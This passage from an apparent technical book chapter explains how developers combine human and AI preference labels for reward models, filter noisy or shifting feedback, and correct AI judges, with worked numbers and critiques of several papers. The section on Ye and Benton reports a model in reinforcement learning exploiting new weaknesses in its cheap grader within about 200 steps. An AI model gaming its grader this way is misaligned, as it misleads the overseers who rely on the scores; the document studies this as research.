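Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and can afford to have pharmacists label 1,000 of them. On the 9,000 pairs about everyday topics, the AI judge is right 90% of the time and the pharmacists 80%. On the other 1,000, which are about medicines, the judge is right 50% of the time and the pharmacists 95%. The judge alone would get 8,600 labels right. Sending all the medical pairs to the pharmacists raises this to 9,050. But if the pharmacists get 1,000 pairs at random, the total falls to 8,555, because most of their labels replace more accurate ones from the judge.

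The difficulty is finding the pairs on which the judge is weak. In hybrid preference routing, a method from Miranda and colleagues, a developer starts with pairs that have both human and AI labels. The developer trains reward models on many mixtures of the two and records how well each model performs on a benchmark. A second model learns to predict that performance from the kinds of pair for which the mixture used human labels, and the developer picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. The method chooses labels by their effect on the trained reward model, which is the right aim, but a benchmark that rewards friendly answers would lead the developer to pick the wrong mixture.

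*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead routes pairs during training. Its method, PrefVLM, trains simulated robots using comparisons between short clips. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, labels each pair by which clip is closer to a written goal, such as opening a door. PrefVLM then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this label and the prediction of the reward model being trained. For a definite label, the divergence is −log of the probability the reward model assigns to that label.

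There are two thresholds. Suppose they are 0.7 and 2.3:

- If the reward model gives the label a probability of 60%, the divergence is 0.51 and PrefVLM accepts the label.
- At 5%, the divergence is 3.0 and PrefVLM flips the label, without asking anyone.
- At 30%, the divergence is 1.2, so the pair joins a pool from which people label a random selection, as far as the budget allows.

In practice, the lower threshold includes a term for how widely the divergences vary. This term's weight shrinks during training, so PrefVLM is more tolerant of noisy labels early on. The human labels train the reward model and also improve the vision-language model.

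On five robot tasks, PrefVLM performed as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE, a standard method that uses only human labels, did with 2,000. When the vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, PrefVLM needed only 500. A version that randomly chose which pairs people labelled also beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels, but did worse than the full method. So part of the benefit came from adding AI labels, and part from how PrefVLM chose which pairs to send to people.

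Filtering the AI labels without any human labels failed. The reward model had learned from the same noisy labels it was supposed to check, and the filter amplified its errors. Human labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the vision-language model and the reward model make the same mistake, the divergence is low and PrefVLM accepts the label. For the medicine pair, a judge and a reward model that both favour friendly answers would agree on B, and no person would see the pair. To find such errors, people have to label some pairs that the models agree on.

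### Correcting the judge's average

A random sample of human labels includes those pairs. It can also correct a judge's average without anyone knowing which of its labels are wrong. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and in its plain form the estimate is

(AI average on many pairs) + (average of human label − AI label on a shared sample).

For example, a developer might want to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them. The judge and human annotators both label another 200 pairs from the same source. The judge picks the longer answer in 71% of these, and people pick it in 58%. The estimate is 70% + (58% − 71%) = 57%. The judge's bias toward long answers raises both of its averages by about the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it.

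The human-only estimate was already 58%, and adding the judge's labels makes the estimate more precise. With 200 human labels, the standard error of the 58% is 3.5 percentage points. Suppose only the judge picked the longer answer on 30 of those 200 pairs, and only the person did on 4. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then 2.8 points, which would take about 310 labels to reach with human labels alone.

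This works only if the shared sample is random. If the 200 pairs were ones that routing had sent to people, they would be unusually hard, and the gap between people and the judge on those pairs would be a misleading estimate of the gap on the others.

The developer can also give the judge less influence by multiplying its part by a number, λ:

human average + λ(AI average on many pairs − AI average on the shared sample).

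This is the plain estimate when λ = 1, and it doesn't use the judge when λ = 0. In the example, the best λ is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points and makes the estimate from 200 labels about as precise as one from 350 human labels alone. For training, the same formula applies with losses in place of averages. The developer adds the loss on the human labels to λ times the difference between the two AI losses.

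### How many human labels can correction save?

The corrected estimate needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as an estimate from human labels alone would need for the same precision, however many AI labels there are. Here ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so the developer still needs at least 56% as many human labels, and another million AI labels would make almost no difference.

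More generally, when a developer uses a judge to measure how often a model answers correctly, unbiased correction can save at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge, which marks each answer right or wrong, is also correct 90% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the model and the judge each make 100 errors. The most useful judge with that many errors catches all 100 wrong answers but also marks 100 correct answers as wrong, so even with this judge, half of the answers marked wrong are correct.

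For that judge, ρ² is 0.44, and any other division of its 100 errors gives a lower value. The developer therefore still needs at least 56% of the human labels. For a model with accuracy p, the fraction is 1/(2p), which is above one half unless the model is perfect. This argument assumes that the judge does better than chance. A judge that was correct 98% of the time could lower the fraction to about 19%. The limit matters most for the strongest new models, because a developer may have no better model to judge them.

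Errors in the human labels also reduce the saving. If people flip 20% of labels at random, and each of the two answers is equally likely to be the better one, even a perfect judge's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.6 with the human labels. Correction can then save at most 36% of those labels. Correction also moves the estimate towards what the annotators say on average, so it preserves any mistake they share.

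### Allowing some bias

These limits apply to methods that remove all of the judge's bias on average. In September 2026, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, proposed leaving some of it in when the judge is good. Each training step combines three gradients, which are the directions in which the labels push the model:

a × (human labels) + b × (AI labels on many pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels on the shared sample).

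With a = 1, this is the unbiased correction, and b does the job of λ. With a = 0 and b = 1, it uses only the judge. If B is the difference between the average gradients from AI and human labels, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B. When there are plenty of AI labels, the best value of a is

a = B²/(B² + V),

where V is the lowest variance that an unbiased method can reach.

The same formula applies to the estimate of how often people prefer longer answers. There the judge's bias is about 13 points and the best unbiased estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a is 0.96 and the human labels dominate. If the judge's bias were only 1 point, a would be 0.13, and the typical error would fall from 2.6 points to about 1.

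But the developer has to estimate the bias from the same few human labels. In the example, 200 labels measure it only to within about 3 points, too imprecise to tell a bias of 1 point from one of 4. ABC-Align keeps adjusting a and b during training, so it can draw on many batches. Frankel and colleagues prove that, for reward models and DPO, its average error approaches that of the best fixed values of a and b.

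They tested their method by keeping a small share of a dataset's original labels as the trusted ones and replacing the rest with simulated AI labels. With 1% trusted labels and 20% of the others flipped, a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B reached 77% accuracy with their method, 70% with PP-SSL (an unbiased method that tunes λ during training) and 64% with the trusted labels alone. With DPO on UltraFeedback, 5% trusted labels and 10% of the others flipped, the corresponding scores were 72%, 69% and 64%.

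Random flips are an easy test for a method meant to handle systematic errors, because they leave the better answer ahead on average. Simply pooling all the labels should therefore have worked well too, but it reached only 67% in the DPO test. The trusted labels in UltraFeedback also come from language models' ratings, so that test doesn't involve people's preferences.

A further test used actual reward models as the AI labellers, with 5% trusted labels. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the labeller matched the dataset's labels. The other columns show the accuracy of the trained reward model.

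| AI labeller | Agreement | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align does best in every row, even the last, where the scorer is untrained and agrees with the labels half the time. Such a scorer should add almost no information, so the 5-point gain over the trusted labels alone must come largely from something else, such as steadier training. The same effect may account for some of the gain in the other rows. Qwen2.5-0.5B also led to a better reward model than Llama-3.2-1B, although its labels were worse.

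### Curating 40 million pairs

ABC-Align changes how much the labels count without changing the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people and models work on the labels themselves. They collected 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Human annotators took part in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Each round went roughly as follows:

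1. Annotators check a small set of pairs, called the gold set. They have to use a search engine for facts and have a language model run any code. They can consult AI assistants but remain responsible for the final label.
2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the gold set shows where it is wrong or unsure.
3. For each gold pair, the pipeline looks for similar unchecked pairs. It takes eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
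4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

The second stage involved no people. The pipeline kept a pair if its label matched the judgement of the best reward model from the first stage, and otherwise sent it to the AI judges. It also trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. About 5 million pairs needed no new labels because their original labels matched the judgements of this model and of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

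The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. More data alone can't explain the improvement, because in an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million extra pairs without curation didn't improve on the starting model.

In experiments on the first round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 compared with plain AI labelling.

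The human labels helped mainly because of how the annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 when annotators also had AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. Reward models trained on the three groups' pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators started, so the gain of 0.4 may be chance. For the medicine pair, giving the annotator a drug reference may therefore help more than replacing an AI judge with a hurried person.

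Flipping the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average further, to 88.6. Flipping suspect labels usually made results worse in Yeh and Li's benchmark, but this pipeline checks labels repeatedly, so most of the ones it flipped may have been wrong. It's hard to be sure, because the researchers couldn't repeat the whole process with parts left out.

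### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Developers usually train a model to imitate *demonstrations* (example answers, often written by people) before preference training. If the demonstrations contain errors, the model learns those too. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines whether preference training on unreliable comparisons can then correct these errors.

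In most of their experiments, a small model stood in for an unreliable person. It wrote demonstrations for a larger model to imitate and later compared the larger model's answers. On mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, the larger model did better than the small one after this imitation training. But several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons then brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the larger model worse.

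The strength of the penalty, β, explains much of this. With a small β, the model moved far from its starting point and learned the errors in the comparisons, while a large β kept it too close to that point to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations. When the comparisons were always correct, a small β worked best and DPO did improve the model.

The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to change the demonstrations:

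1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half that it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the original demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the annotator prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised demonstrations, and repeat.

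A wrong comparison can now do only limited damage, because it replaces just one demonstration with a worse one. Starting from scratch also lets the model change a great deal without building on the previous model's errors. The method beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Accepting new answers without any comparison made the model worse, so even unreliable feedback was useful.

Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. That's true if the new answers are right at least as often as the originals. But suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 pairs, the original in 60 and the new one in 40. The annotator then has to be right more than 60% of the time for the revised set to be better than the original. This is less of a worry at first, because the larger models outperformed their training data,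 but the demonstrations get harder to beat as they improve.

The researchers also tried the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write a demonstration and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. One person explained the machine-learning method "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did. DPO with a small β also improved the model quickly before levelling off, so preference training failed outright only in the simulations. Comparing these answers may have been easy enough for people to do well in a hurry. DPO was also the only preference-training method that Ye and colleagues tested, so their results may not apply to training with a separate reward model.

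### When an expert and a judge disagree

Skywork's annotators had the final say over the AI tools they used, and ABC-Align also treats the human labels as correct. Whether human labels should override an AI model's judgements depends on the question.

Whether two medicines interact is a factual question. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time on these questions, an AI judge is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the pharmacist is right 68% of the time. If the judge's accuracy drops to 60% on answers that are friendly but wrong, the pharmacist is right in 93% of their disagreements about those answers. But on a type of question where the judge is right 99% of the time, the pharmacist is right in only 16% of their disagreements.

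Neither human labels nor AI judgements should always take precedence on a factual question. The choice between them should depend on how accurate each is on that kind of question, and for questions about drugs, a drug reference is better than both. Frankel and colleagues followed this principle in an experiment on school mathematics, where the trusted signal came from checking the answer rather than from a person's opinion.

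Once the facts in a medical warning are right, its length is a question of value, so whether the annotator's choice or the AI judge's should prevail depends on the annotator's role. Suppose a nurse prefers a short version and the judge picks a long one. If the developer wants to know what this nurse prefers, the judge can't show that she is wrong about her own preference, even if it predicts most people's choices perfectly.

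If the developer wants to know what users in general prefer, an AI judge corrected with a random sample of users may predict the majority's preference better than the nurse does. If it does, the developer can give the judge's label more weight than hers.

Whether to correct a human label that disagrees with a model therefore depends on whether there is a fact to recover. PrefVLM flips labels that strongly contradict the reward model, which makes some sense when there is such a fact. Applied to the nurse's label, this rule would record her as preferring the warning she had rejected.

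## Learning from feedback as it arrives

Suppose the nurse who rejected long medical warnings in March starts choosing them in June. A developer with a fixed dataset can sort the nurse's labels by date and look for when they changed. When feedback arrives as a stream, the developer has to decide what to do with the first June label before seeing the second.

Most filters for fixed datasets need the whole dataset. Selective DPO trains six models on halves of it, and Dawid-Skene goes back over every label in each round. A model that learns from a stream may see each item only once, or keep it briefly in a small buffer. It can also lose old skills, because training on new questions changes the parameters that store what it learned from earlier ones (*catastrophic forgetting*). The behaviour people want may change during training, and the filter itself learns from earlier labels, including wrong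 ones.

### Replaying old examples

The usual remedy for forgetting is a replay buffer, which mixes stored examples into later training. In *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers trained with replay forgot the first task faster when some labels were wrong. This was probably because replay repeatedly trained them on the wrong labels.

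In this method, new images wait in a temporary buffer until it fills. For each label, a filter then links images that a neural network represents similarly, and gives a high score to those with many strong links. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" should have few links to the other "cats", so it probably won't enter the long-term buffer. The main network learns from all the images without their labels, using contrastive representation learning. A copy of it then learns to classify using only the long-term buffer. The filter relies on correctly labelled images forming the largest cluster under each label, so it can't detect a mistake that most annotators make.

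*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) applied replay to preferences. The model learned to write good chat replies, then summaries, then positive film reviews, with 1% of the earlier data kept for replay. For each stored prompt, COPR calculates how probable each stored answer should have become, and penalises later versions of the model for departing from those targets. In the simplest version, with two answers, the target multiplies the chosen answer's old odds by e^(1/β). COPR treats every label as correct, so a flipped label sets a target that favours the worse answer, and the penalty then makes that error harder to correct later.

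### How RiCL works

*Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents RiCL, a system for language models that combines a filter, a preference loss and label-free learning. RiCL learns relation classification, the task of naming how two things in a sentence are connected. For "Okafor left Delta Labs, the firm she had started", the right label might be "founder". The model proposes a label, a person supplies a correction that may be wrong, and the system stores the corrections in a buffer.

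A second model, the *purifier*, trains on each buffer and then scores every correction:

score = logit(given label) − highest logit of any other label.

A logit is the raw number that a model gives a label before converting the numbers into probabilities. If the purifier's logits are 4.0 for "founder", 2.5 for "employee" and less for everything else, the correction "founder" scores 1.5 and "employee" scores −1.5. RiCL then sorts the corrections:

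1. Items that score zero or more go into a clean holding buffer, and items with negative scores go into a suspect one.
2. When a holding buffer fills up, the newest version of the purifier scores its items again.
3. An item whose score has kept its sign moves to the matching replay buffer, clean or suspect. If the sign has changed, RiCL discards the item.

The score is positive exactly when the given label is the purifier's top prediction, so RiCL keeps such labels however small the margin. The second scoring checks whether the purifier's prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct.

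The purifier also judges labels that it has just trained on, so it may have memorised some of the wrong ones. A noise-tolerant loss is supposed to limit this. Yang and colleagues name generalised cross-entropy, which is normally (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model gives the label and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this approaches the ordinary loss, −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which, like the term that ROPO adds to DPO, has an upper limit.

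But the formula in the paper is the logistic loss for a two-way choice with its sign reversed, and minimising it would train the purifier to contradict the labels. The code presumably uses a different loss, since the system works, but the paper doesn't make clear which loss produced the results.

The main model trains on the items that passed the filter, both new and replayed. After ordinary supervised training, it learns from a contrastive preference loss that sets the human correction against five alternatives. For each alternative, the loss is

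−log σ(log p(correction) − log p(alternative)),

which simplifies to −log[p(correction)/(p(correction) + p(alternative))]. If the model gives "founder" a probability of 0.6 and "employee" 0.3, the correction's share is 67% and the loss is 0.41. With the two probabilities swapped, the loss is 1.10.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a form of DPO, but it has no reference model and no β, so nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. (They abbreviate it as IPO, but it is unrelated to the squared loss of the same name that Galatolo and Beloucif tested.) RiCL draws the alternatives at random, favoring wrong labels to which the purifier assigns higher probability, so they may not include the main model's prediction that the person corrected. This is odd because the method's stated aim is to learn from the gap between predictions and corrections.

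RiCL still uses the text of suspect items. It makes four altered copies of each one by replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping two words, and deleting words at random. Contrastive representation learning then trains the model to give the copies similar internal representations and to separate them from those of other texts. Wrong labels can't do any harm at this step because the loss doesn't use labels, but an alteration can do harm if it changes the meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "do not take these together" reverses the advice, and this training would push the model to represent both versions alike.

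### RiCL's results

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on two datasets of labelled sentences, Tacred and FewRel. They split each dataset into ten tasks that arrived in order with a little overlap, and made 20% of the labels wrong. In the table, accuracy is the average over all ten tasks at the end of training. Forgetting is how many percentage points a model's accuracy on a task fell, on average, from just after it learned the task to the end of training.

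| Method | Tacred accuracy | Tacred forgetting | FewRel accuracy | FewRel forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in order, no protection | 64.7% | 30.4 | 68.1% | 28.2 |
| Ordinary replay | 66.4% | 16.9 | 74.4% | 15.7 |
| I-LoRA + SL | 74.3% | 5.9 | 81.9% | 9.4 |
| RiCL | 82.7% | 1.7 | 84.8% | 7.9 |
| All tasks at once + SL | 84.0% | | 91.0% | |

The strongest competitor combined I-LoRA, a method for reducing forgetting, with SL, a noise-tolerant loss. RiCL beat this combination by 8.4 points on Tacred and 2.9 on FewRel, and on Tacred it came close to a model that learned all the tasks together.

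It's unclear where most of that lead comes from. Removing the purifier, which Yang and colleagues call indispensable, lowered accuracy on Tacred by only 1.5 points, to 81.2%, still almost 7 points ahead of I-LoRA + SL. Removing the preference loss lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and removing the contrastive representation learning lowered it by 0.3. No test removed all three. Task order mattered more than any of these parts, since RiCL's accuracy on Tacred was 82.7%, 79.0% and 80.7% in three different orders.

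Without the purifier, forgetting rose from 1.7 to 6.8 points. Forgetting depends on how well the model did at first, and final accuracy hardly changed, so the model without the purifier must have been about 3 points more accurate just after learning each task. Losing that early advantage accounts for most of the extra forgetting. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure becomes unreliable when many labels are wrong. With half the labels wrong, it was −2.2, which would mean the model remembered the tasks better than it first learned them.

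At that noise level, RiCL's accuracy on Tacred was still 74.0%. The noisy labels carried information because a Tacred task has four main relations, and the researchers spread the errors evenly over the other labels in the task. The true label appears 50% of the time and each of the three wrong ones about 17% of the time, so the true label is three times as common as any other. With only two possible labels, as in a preference pair, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

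The results at 40% noise contain errors. One table gives RiCL's accuracy on Tacred as 79.6% with forgetting of −3.8, while three others give 78.7% with forgetting of 3.7. The average accuracy over the ten separate tasks is also 78.7%. For FewRel, the paper gives 65.8% as the best competing result at 40% noise, but that is the method's result at 20% noise. The detailed table gives 44.9% for the same method at 40%. The best competing result at 40% noise is 64.5%, against RiCL's 83.8%, so the error understates RiCL's lead. However, the comparison at 40% omits I-LoRA + SL, the strongest competitor at 20% noise. No later version of the paper seems to have corrected the tables.

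A larger problem is that no human gave any feedback. The researchers changed some of the true labels at random and treated the result as human corrections. Real people's errors are likely to be harder to filter out. A hurried user who sees the label "employee" may accept it even if it is wrong, and a filter based on a model's predictions will miss that error because it agrees with the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the purifier may not cope with biased, adversarial or context-dependent errors, and that RiCL handles only feedback on single turns. Relation classification also has a short list of labels and usually a right answer, so it doesn't test whether the method can learn what people value in an open-ended reply.

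An agent can learn from a stream of real human feedback, at least in a simple setting. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) had people give instructions to an agent and approve or disapprove as they watched it act. Suhr and Artzi turned each reaction directly into a reward, without a purifier like RiCL's. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points.

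### Updating a reward model in one pass

Much of RiCL's method is for deciding what to store. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a reward model that can be trained on each comparison without storing it afterward.

To get the best estimate after every new label, a developer ordinarily has to refit the reward model to all the labels so far. With t labels, each refit takes computation proportional to t log t. If pairs arrive in batches of eight until there are 6,400, making one pass over all the data so far after each batch means reading about 2.6 million labels in total, compared with 6,400 if the model learns from each label only once.

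Li and colleagues assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which come from the last layer of a language model. Training only has to find the weights, θ. Let z be the difference between the two answers' features, and let y be 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The update is

θ_new = θ − ηH⁻¹(σ(z·θ) − y)z.

The term σ(z·θ) is the predicted probability that the first answer wins, so the bracket is the prediction error. If the model predicted 90%, the error is −0.1 when the first answer wins and 0.9 when it loses. The number η sets the step size. The matrix H summarises how much information earlier comparisons have given about each combination of features, and dividing by it makes the steps smaller for combinations with plenty of evidence. After each step, H grows a little and the method can discard the comparison.

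Each new label therefore takes the same amount of computation, however many came before it. That amount isn't negligible, though, because H has nearly 17 million entries when there are 4,096 features. Li and colleagues use an approximation that avoids building the whole matrix.

A test of the method used UltraFeedback with features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The algorithm chose 6,400 pairs to learn from, favouring those whose feature differences were least covered by its past data. The reward model reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, compared with 69.8% in 4,982 seconds for a similar method that refits. This difference in accuracy is small, and with randomly chosen pairs the one-pass method was slightly less accurate than refitting (69.0% against 69.5%). The one-pass method was about three times as fast, a much smaller speed-up than one would expect from the number of labels, probably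 because computing the features takes much of the time in both methods.

The one-pass method discards each comparison after using it, so if a developer later discovers that an annotator was guessing, there are no stored labels to remove. The theory also assumes that the correct weights never change. Suppose that 900 of the first 1,000 labels on some kind of question favoured long warnings, and users then switched completely to short ones. A model fitted equally to all the labels would need another 800 before it scored the two equally. The one-pass method approximates that fit, so it would also adapt slowly.

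### A judge that drifts away from the expert

A reward model can also become outdated even when nobody's preferences have changed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a cheap grader stands in for an expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, another copy of the same model graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments and graded the plans, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

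They measured agreement by taking several answers to each prompt and checking whether the grader and the expert scored the same ones above average. They then averaged the resulting correlations over prompts. Agreement fell as training went on. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, while the grader's scores kept rising. The expert's standards had not changed, but the model had started to write different answers, which the grader judged poorly.

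The remedy was to collect new expert feedback on the model's latest answers and train the grader on it. Training against the original grader achieved only 8% of the improvement on stories, and 39% on research plans, that training directly on the expert's scores did. With regular updates to the grader, training achieved about 80% of that improvement on stories using up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, or all of it using a third as many. On research plans, it achieved all of the improvement using a tenth as many.

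When the grader learned from the expert's written reasons, its agreement with the expert held up well between updates. When it learned only from numerical scores, each update restored agreement on the current answers, but the language model found new weaknesses in the grader within about 200 steps. Preference labels hold even less information than scores, so they might have the same problem, although Ye and Benton didn't test them.

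Changing the grader's instructions took fewer resources but was less effective, recovering at most about 35% of the possible improvement. After the first round of training, new instructions generally didn't restore agreement to its original level. The instructions were no better when the expert was shown answers on which the grader was uncertain, or on which the two disagreed most, than when the answers were chosen at random.

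These results come from one or two runs per method, and the expert was an AI model, whose repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. People may be less consistent than that, and their standards can change. But the experiment shows that if the people giving feedback start to disagree with a filter more often, this doesn't prove that they have become careless or changed their minds. They may be seeing a new kind of output from the model.

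### A change of mind or a mistake?

Suppose users have preferred long medical warnings for a year, and the filter has learned this. Then they begin to prefer short ones, perhaps because more of them now read the answers on a watch. The first labels for short warnings are correct, but the filter cannot distinguish them from errors.

If RiCL's sorting rule applied to these pairs, the early labels for "short" would get a negative score, and probably a second one when the holding buffer filled up. RiCL would then move them to the suspect buffer, where the main model learns from their text but not from the preference. The purifier trains on all the labels, so it would eventually learn to prefer "short". The scores of the "short" labels still in the holding buffer would then change from negative to positive, and RiCL would discard those labels. Only "short" labels that arrived later would count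 as clean. Meanwhile, the clean replay buffer would still be full of labels for "long", because RiCL re-scores items before they enter that buffer but not afterwards. Replay, which is meant to prevent forgetting, would therefore keep reinforcing the old preference.

The opposite policy is to trust new labels more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) that changes in preference "appear as label noise" to ordinary DPO. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present, t is the time of the label, and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. When the researchers simulated changes in preference by switching the reward model that produced the labels, NS-DPO did much better than methods that ignored time. They also report that it matched DPO when preferences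 stayed the same.

But NS-DPO doesn't distinguish changes in preference from errors. If a careless group of annotators starts work today, their labels get the most weight. A single rate of forgetting also can't suit both stable facts and changing tastes, so old labels lose weight even when they are still correct. After 100 steps, a pharmacist's label on a rare drug interaction has less than 1% of its original weight, even though the pharmacology is the same.

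A better approach is to consider the new labels together. Suppose that 90% of labels used to favour long warnings, that 90% would favour short ones after a change, and that the developer initially gives that change a 1% chance. Each label favouring short warnings multiplies the odds of a change by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The first raises the probability of a change to 8%, the second to 45% and the third to 88%. A filter that judged each label separately against the old pattern would reject all three.

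This calculation works only if the three people decide independently. Three labels from one tired annotator, or from people who misread the same new instruction, are much weaker evidence. Someone could also fake a change to mislead the model.

Even a real person's change of answer is hard to interpret. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The analysis covered 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The order of the patients and their features varied so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

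Participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted more. People who took longer were less consistent, so haste doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Sixty answers is a small sample, so some of the differences between one person's models must come from chance. But the predictions matched less often the further apart the sessions were, which chance alone wouldn't produce. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. For people whose answers and fitted models were both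 unstable, a trained model's error rate was 5–16% higher than for stable participants, and it grew over time.

Asking annotators the same question twice in one session and again weeks later can separate errors from changes in preference. Suppose annotators have firm preferences but press the wrong button 10% of the time. Two answers to the same question will then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), however far apart they are. If answers given minutes apart differ 18% of the time but answers given weeks apart differ 30% of the time, a constant error rate can't explain the increase. The increase would be consistent with about 19% of the preferences having reversed. Around 200 repeated questions at each interval would usually be enough to detect a difference of this size.

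A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time.

 An audit should include some pairs with a known right answer, such as those that a drug reference settles. Together with the repeated questions, these help to distinguish several causes that all look like noise to a filter:

| Cause | Same question, minutes apart | Same question, weeks apart | Pairs with a known answer |
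|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers often differ | Differ about as often | More errors |
| No settled opinion | Answers often differ | Differ about as often | No change |
| Changed preference | Answers rarely differ | Differ more often | No change |
| Misread new instructions | Answers rarely differ | Differ more often | More errors, if the pairs test that point |
| New kinds of answer from the model | Answers rarely differ | Rarely differ | No change |

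The second row matters because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argued, some annotators have no earlier preference to change. The last row describes what Ye and Benton's experiment would look like with consistent human experts. The experts would answer the old questions as they did before, and would disagree with the filter only about the model's latest replies.

All of these checks need the original labels, with dates and some record of who gave them. A developer can set suspect labels aside during training and restore them if people working independently later agree with them. How long to wait depends on the question. If a regulator issues a new warning about two medicines, the pharmacist's first label after it is already right, and checking the warning is quicker and safer than waiting for two more votes. If the question is how long a warning should be, a few days' delay does little harm.

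Repeated choices can show that someone's preference has changed, but not whether the model should follow the change. A participant who considers fewer features after 200 kidney comparisons may have worked out what matters, or may just be tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that choices alone don't distinguish the two. The developer could show the nurse her March and June choices together, ask which she stands by and why, and treat the June label as a mistake if she takes it back.

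## Feedback from the users of deployed products

A developer can ask the nurse which of her two choices she stands by, but can't do that with a chatbot's millions of users. Most of them never rate a reply. The developer gets occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, plus a record of what users did next.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An *explicit signal* is something users do to judge a reply, such as clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, adding a heart or writing a complaint. An *implicit signal* is something they do for another reason, such as continuing the conversation, leaving, rephrasing a question or keeping code the model wrote.

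Implicit signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone who asks about two medicines and leaves after one reply may have got the answer or given up. A follow-up message is often clearer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method in which the model reassesses its reply given the user's next message. If the user asks for a more direct answer, training makes the filler words less likely and reinforces the answer itself. Training this way on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved scores for alignment and instruction following. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains on users' follow-up messages. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but it predicts major gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations with users.

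When users give a reply a thumbs up or down, they have no second reply to compare it with. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether annotators had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But every answer in that test had a label, whereas users of a live product decide which replies to label.

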